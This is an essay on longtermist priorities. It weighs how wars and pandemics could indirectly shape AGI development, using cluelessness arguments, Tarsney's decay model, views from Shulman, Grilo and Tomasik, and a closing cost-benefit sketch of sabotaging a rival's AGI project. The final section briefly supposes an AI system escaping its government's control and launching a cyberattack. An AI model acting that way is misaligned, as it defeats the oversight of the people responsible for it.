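| Type of disaster | Share of disasters | Odds of a good outcome afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war between great powers | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| Severe pandemic | 35% | 58% | −2 points |
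| Nuclear war followed by a very long recovery | 15% | 60% | None |
| Disaster that brings rivals together | 10% | 67% | +7 points |

The average change is a fall of 4 points, but no disaster in the table has that effect. A funder who relied on the average would greatly underestimate the benefit of preventing a limited war and value preventing a pandemic at twice the correct amount. For the last type of disaster in the table, the funder would get the direction of the effect wrong.

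Uncertainty about the direction of a single disaster's effect raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an analyst thinks a pandemic has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the odds of a good outcome by 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising them by 10. The expected indirect loss is 2 points, about three times the direct loss if 1 per cent of such pandemics cause extinction. If the chance of a fall were 50 per cent, the expected indirect loss would be zero, and below about 47 per cent, the expected gain would outweigh the risk of extinction. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance is 47 or 60 per cent, so an analyst should report the results for both directions as well as the average.

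## Should indirect effects change what longtermists work on?

A funder whose model shows a loss under some assumptions and a gain under others still has to decide where to put the money. Some philosophers doubt that such uncertain effects can guide the decision. Longtermists who think these effects can guide it are divided over whether to try to prevent wars and pandemics or to work on AGI directly.

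### Can effects this uncertain guide a choice?

In lecture slides, Greaves describes the worry that people may never "have the faintest idea" which of two actions will turn out better overall. She thinks this would be a problem for any plausible moral theory, even one that does not judge actions purely by their results, because every plausible theory gives results some weight.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Simple cluelessness comes from effects nobody could foresee. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of many later events, so it could lead to the birth of a tyrant. But leaving the stranger alone is just as likely to do so, and Greaves argues that people can treat such possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know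 how to weigh them.

The effects of a disaster on AGI are a clear case of complex cluelessness. A war could intensify the race to build AGI by embittering governments, or end it by leaving only one power able to compete. These reasons are not symmetric, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

The orthodox answer is to put a best-guess probability on every effect, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Greaves accepts that this may be right, though she suspects it misses something. One alternative is to use a range of probabilities and rule out an option only if another does better across the entire range. Suppose a funder thinks a pandemic could change the chance of a good outcome from AGI by between −10 and +10 percentage points. If the funder counts only humanity's long-term prospects, preventing the pandemic looks better than not preventing it at one end of the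 range and worse at the other, so this rule allows the funder to pay for prevention or not. The rule would allow many other choices too, so although it is safe from error, it gives little guidance.

Another proposal is to set aside the effects people are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This clearly favors prevention, because a pandemic would certainly kill people. But someone who decides this way no longer uses indirect effects to set priorities.

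### How quickly influence fades

Even if a funder knew the direction of an effect, the effect might not last. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the importance of the far future grows faster than people's ability to influence it shrinks. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined to only somewhat better than chance about five years ahead. Tarsney also finds it hard to name people who correctly predicted the effects of their choices over centuries.

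His model compares two ways of spending $1 million. One helps people alive today. The other slightly raises the chance that the world will be in some better state a thousand years from now, such as still having a civilisation. After that, events that make the spending irrelevant occur at a constant rate of *r* per year. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new intelligent species might replace one that had died out. The chance that the spending still makes a difference after *t* more years is e^(−*rt*), so on average the difference lasts 1/*r* years. The expected benefit is

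*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the change in probability that the money buys and *v*(*t*) is how much better the good state is in each year.

If people eventually settle other stars, *v* grows roughly with the cube of time, because they spread outwards in all directions. The fading is exponential, so it eventually outweighs this growth, but that may take a very long time.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, as published in *Synthese* (2023), uses deliberately cautious inputs. It assumes that $1 million improves the odds by only 2 in 100 trillion, and compares this with spending the money on vitamin A supplements in poor countries. If humanity settles space, the long-term option is better when *r* is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below about one event in 83 million years.

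The result changes when Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the inputs. Even with only a one in a million chance that people settle space and that nullifying events are extremely rare, the long-term option is at least 47 times as good as the supplements. He is uneasy that this conclusion can rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

The model gives less weight to most effects of a survivable disaster. Tarsney suggests that changes to institutions or values may fade faster than the difference between survival and extinction, because later generations can undo them or would have made the same changes anyway. Evidence from smaller shocks fits this, since trust recovers about two decades after an epidemic and far-right parties lose most of their gains within ten years of a banking crisis.

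Lock-in is the main reason to think that some effects could last much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a war's effect on values would normally last 100 years on average, but would last a million years if somebody built AGI while those values were dominant and made them permanent:

| Chance of lock-in | Average duration of the effect | Share of the average due to lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | None |
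| 0.01% | 200 years | 50% |
| 1% | 10,100 years | 99% |

People who think lock-in has a 1 per cent chance can therefore ignore almost everything that happens in the other 99 per cent. They also have less to predict, because they only need to know how a war would change the world in the years before AGI, and can then assume that AGI preserves the result. But Tetlock's experts had trouble forecasting even five years ahead, and few of them had to predict politics after a nuclear war, which would probably be harder. The calculation also gives great weight to a small probability, which made Tarsney uneasy.

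Tomasik deals with the problem more simply in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He suggests multiplying the expected benefit of any action by the chance that the outcome depends on what people do now. For avoiding an AGI arms race, he says that chance is at least 33 per cent and probably higher, so doubts about whether people can change history would reduce the value of acting by at most two-thirds. He points out that individuals have sometimes mattered a great deal even in dealings between great powers. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, may have prevented a nuclear war in 1983 by judging that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Tomasik's discount does not cover doubts about whether the change would be for the better.

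### Grilo and Shulman on nuclear war

When Vasco Grilo and Carl Shulman argued about priorities in an exchange on nuclear war, Grilo thought it would be a suspicious convergence if the best ways to reduce the immediate harm of a nuclear war were also the best ways to reduce its indirect harm. A funder who chose a project because it would feed the most people in a nuclear winter would be lucky if that project also had the best effect on AGI development. Anyone who cares mainly about the indirect effects would do better to choose projects that target them.

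Grilo noted that grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had directed about $15.3 million towards nuclear risk, mostly to limit the immediate damage. He preferred research on permanent totalitarianism, and thought that making China more democratic might reduce that risk better than preventing it from dominating the world after a war. He also wanted someone to study how a small AI catastrophe would affect later AI risks, which seemed to him more relevant than studying disasters unrelated to AI.

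His objection applies better to limiting the damage of a war than to preventing it. Preventing a war prevents both its direct and indirect harm, so no coincidence is needed. Food supplies for poor neutral countries could save an enormous number of lives, but would probably have little effect on who builds AGI. Shulman would judge this kind of help mainly by the lives it saves, and Grilo agreed that it would do little for the long-term future.

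Shulman thinks nuclear war would do great harm to the long-term future, but still gives work on it a very low priority. He has favoured giving nuclear work unrelated to AI less than 1 per cent of what he would allocate to AI at the margin, mainly for research and unusually cheap opportunities. He thinks the risks from AI are larger, more imminent, more neglected and easier to reduce. Recent progress in AI has tended to lower that share further. He makes an exception for any highly effective way to make nuclear war less likely, but considers such opportunities extremely scarce.

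He also guessed that any work that helps future generations as cost-effectively as AI work would look tremendous just for the lives it saves now. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that $100 million spent on AI safety raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points, and that a nuclear war would lower it by 10 points. To do as much good in the long run, the same money spent on preventing such a war would have to cut its chance by 0.1 points, say from 5 to 4.9 per cent. If the war would kill a billion people, this would also prevent a million deaths on average, at a cost of $100 each. By comparison, vitamin A supplements cost about $3,000 per life saved, according to the 2021 GiveWell figures that Tarsney uses.

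A project this effective would therefore deserve funding even from people who don't care about the far future. That would change only if AI safety spending were less than a thirtieth as effective as the example assumes. Some ways of preventing war might then be worth funding for their long-term effects even if they weren't the cheapest way to save lives today.

### Working on AGI directly

Tomasik reached a similar conclusion in 2013 from his concern about the race for AGI. He preferred to promote cooperation on AGI directly, along with international cooperation and global governance in general. Preventing disasters would also help, but less directly and less certainly. In the earlier illustration, a severe pandemic made a reckless race only 3 percentage points more likely, so preventing a pandemic that was otherwise certain would reduce that chance less than an agreement that cut it by 4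 points.

He also argued that work on AGI cooperation was underfunded because it was a fringe subject with few visible results. He said he might change his mind if disaster prevention were clearly more neglected. AI safety is no longer a fringe subject, and donors expect to give it well over a billion dollars in 2026, so reassessing this argument requires current figures on how much of that money goes to cooperation between states. His argument about the length of the causal chain does not depend on funding.

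Beckstead defends work on both survivable disasters and extinction risks because he guesses that the two pose roughly similar danger in the long run, with AI as a possible exception. If two problems are about equally important, extra money will usually do more for the one that has received less, so funders as a group should cover both. But the exception for AI has become more important since he wrote in 2015. If AI is by far the largest danger, his reasoning is compatible with putting most new money into it, as Shulman would.

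A specialist's choice may differ from a funder's. An expert on nuclear command systems would take years to become useful in AI alignment, so they might do more good by looking for one of Shulman's rare opportunities. A student who hasn't yet specialised has less reason to try to influence AGI indirectly by working on another problem.

### How values change the answer

Most longtermists think the future is likely to contain far more happiness than suffering, so they consider extinction an enormous loss. Pure negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In 2013 Tomasik thought they might oppose disasters too, because a disaster could lead to a race for AGI and then to more suffering across space. He reversed his view in 2015 because some disasters might cause extinction.

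A short calculation shows how the answer can reverse. Let *e* be the share of disasters that cause extinction, and *k* the proportion by which a survived disaster increases future suffering. Assume that extinction leaves no future suffering at all. Preventing the disaster then reduces expected suffering only if

(1 − *e*) × (1 + *k*) > 1.

The median estimates in the Oxford survey imply that, among catastrophes that kill more than a billion people, about one in ten nuclear wars and one in five engineered pandemics would cause extinction. Suppose a nuclear war that humanity survives would increase future suffering by 20 per cent, and a pandemic it survives by 2 per cent. If extinction means no future suffering, a nuclear war would multiply expected suffering by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so preventing it reduces expected suffering. A pandemic would multiply expected suffering by 0.8 × 1.02 = 0.82,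 so preventing it increases expected suffering.

Tomasik's reason for changing his mind therefore applies more strongly to engineered pathogens, his own example, than to nuclear war, though he changed his mind about both. He made an exception only for AGI, because most AGIs that wiped out humanity would settle space themselves and could spread suffering there. He guessed that even if humans died out in some other way, there was about a 10 per cent chance that another species would evolve and colonise space.

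Someone who values happy lives could accept every number in this calculation and still want to prevent the pandemic, because extinction would prevent future good as well as future suffering. Tomasik thought negative utilitarians should promote concern for suffering and study how to reduce it among wild animals and in the far future. He did not recommend that they spend their time trying to make these disasters more or less likely.

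Tomasik's values also lead him to reject most preparations for recovery. Disaster shelters and space colonies would help humanity survive and perhaps go on to cause suffering on a vast scale, but they would not prevent the chaos that makes war and a race more likely. He adds that they could make disasters more likely if people took less care because they expected to recover.

David Denkenberger favours preparing for recovery, and his comparison of resilient foods with AGI safety counts the survival of civilisation as a benefit. He and Tomasik therefore disagree partly about whether a surviving civilisation would be good. But they might agree on some projects. Tomasik makes a possible exception for measures that substantially help to keep society stable after a disaster that people survive. Resilient foods might qualify, because governments that knew they could feed their people would have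 less reason to ban food exports or seize a neighbour's farmland. A sealed shelter for a few hundred people would do nothing for stability, so Tomasik would have no reason to support it.

### Why people who see benefits still oppose disasters

Even people who think a disaster might give alignment researchers more time or bring rivals together have good reasons to oppose one. It would kill perhaps hundreds of millions of people, and those deaths would be a harm whatever the long-term effects. Most people also accept moral limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a better result. They would reject killing one person to improve the odds of aligned AGI, and an uncertain estimate that a disaster would raise those odds by a few percentage points doesn't justify killing millions.

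Tomasik openly discusses the possible benefits of disasters because he thinks people should not avoid an idea just because it feels wrong. But he writes that people should never support disasters, even if a calculation showed that they improved the far future. His reason is mostly about cooperation, since so many people care deeply about preventing disasters that working against those people would be an inefficient and unwise way to pursue any goal. He recommends looking for improvements that everyone can support, and thinks it would probably be right to oppose disasters whenever this takes very few resources.

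This reason should matter especially to people who worry about AGI, because they need governments, companies and the public to trust their warnings. A group that seemed to welcome a pandemic would quickly and deservedly lose that trust.

An agreed slowdown would also be a better way to gain time than a disaster, because nobody could choose how much a disaster destroyed or which country recovered first. An agreement may be hard to reach, but that is a reason to work on it.

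None of this means everyone has to work on preventing disasters. A researcher can think pandemics are terrible and hope that others prevent them, but still spend a career on alignment.

### Prevention without longtermism

Governments may not need to settle these questions before doing more to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more than governments do now, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

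They consider events that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent risk for the century. If the risk stays constant, that is about 1.85 per cent for each decade. Since such an event would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

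More than half of this risk comes from AI, for which the estimates are the most speculative. Without AI, the same method gives about 0.45 per cent, still more than four times the risk from cars. The nuclear estimate may also be too high, since Shulman and Thornley's own is around 3 per cent. But the case for prevention does not require precise figures. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that value, the $88 billion that President Biden requested for pandemic preparations would have been worth spending if it prevented about 8,800 American deaths on average, compared with the more than one million caused by Covid-19.

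Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using longtermism to justify this spending. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And governments that did accept this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would never tolerate. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to argue for policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

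They leave a smaller role for longtermism in funding things that do little for the present generation, especially refuges that would help civilisation recover. Governments should fund these only to the extent that people are willing to pay for them, but longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more. A negative utilitarian who agreed with Tomasik would want the opposite.

An analysis that counts only present deaths could miss some of what matters for AGI. It would rank a limited war that killed a million people far below a pandemic that killed a hundred million, even if the war were more likely to give a dictator control of AGI. In that case, indirect effects would be a reason for longtermists to give wars between the leading AI powers more attention than ordinary government policy would.

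### Dialogue and sabotage

Longtermists don't have to choose between preventing war and reducing risks from AI when one action does both. OscarD gives the example of official talks between the United States and China on AI standards. Such talks could make accidents with AGI less likely and reduce the fear that might lead one country to attack the other. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 could work the same way, for instance by letting one side explain that a cyberattack came from an AI system it had lost control of.

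Talks are also a fairly safe choice for people who are unsure how a war would affect AGI, because they would lower the risk of a war that killed hundreds of millions and help directly with AI even if the indirect effects of war turned out to be small. But one government might use them to gain time while it raced ahead. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, two countries could also compete harder if the talks revealed that they were nearly level. Negotiators could limit this danger by sharing accident reports and safety methods without revealing how capable their best systems are.

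Sabotage is a much harder choice because, as OscarD notes, aggressively sabotaging a rival's AGI project might buy time for safety work but would raise the risk of escalation. A country could corrupt the rival's software, damage its power supply or attack its data centres. If this widened the leader's advantage, the leader could in theory be more careful, but it might also spend the extra time making its own systems more powerful.

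Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some guidance. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, fearing it would help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. Iraq did not retaliate directly, but Saddam Hussein then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Neither attack started a war at the time, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China does, and it could treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a larger attack.

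A government considering sabotage would have to compare the value of the delay with the added risk of war. Suppose that a successful attack would raise the odds of a good outcome from AGI by 1 percentage point if no war followed, and that a war would lower them by 10 points. If *w* is the chance that the attack starts a war, it improves the odds only if

(1 − *w*) × 1 > *w* × 10,

which means that *w* must be below about 9 per cent. If the attack also made the rival less willing to cooperate, and this cost half a point even without a war, the limit would fall to just under 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a government in a crisis would have little chance of estimating *w* to within a few points. The formula also ignores the people who would die in the war. A 4 per cent chance of a war that killed a billion people would pass both tests, at an average cost of 40 million lives.
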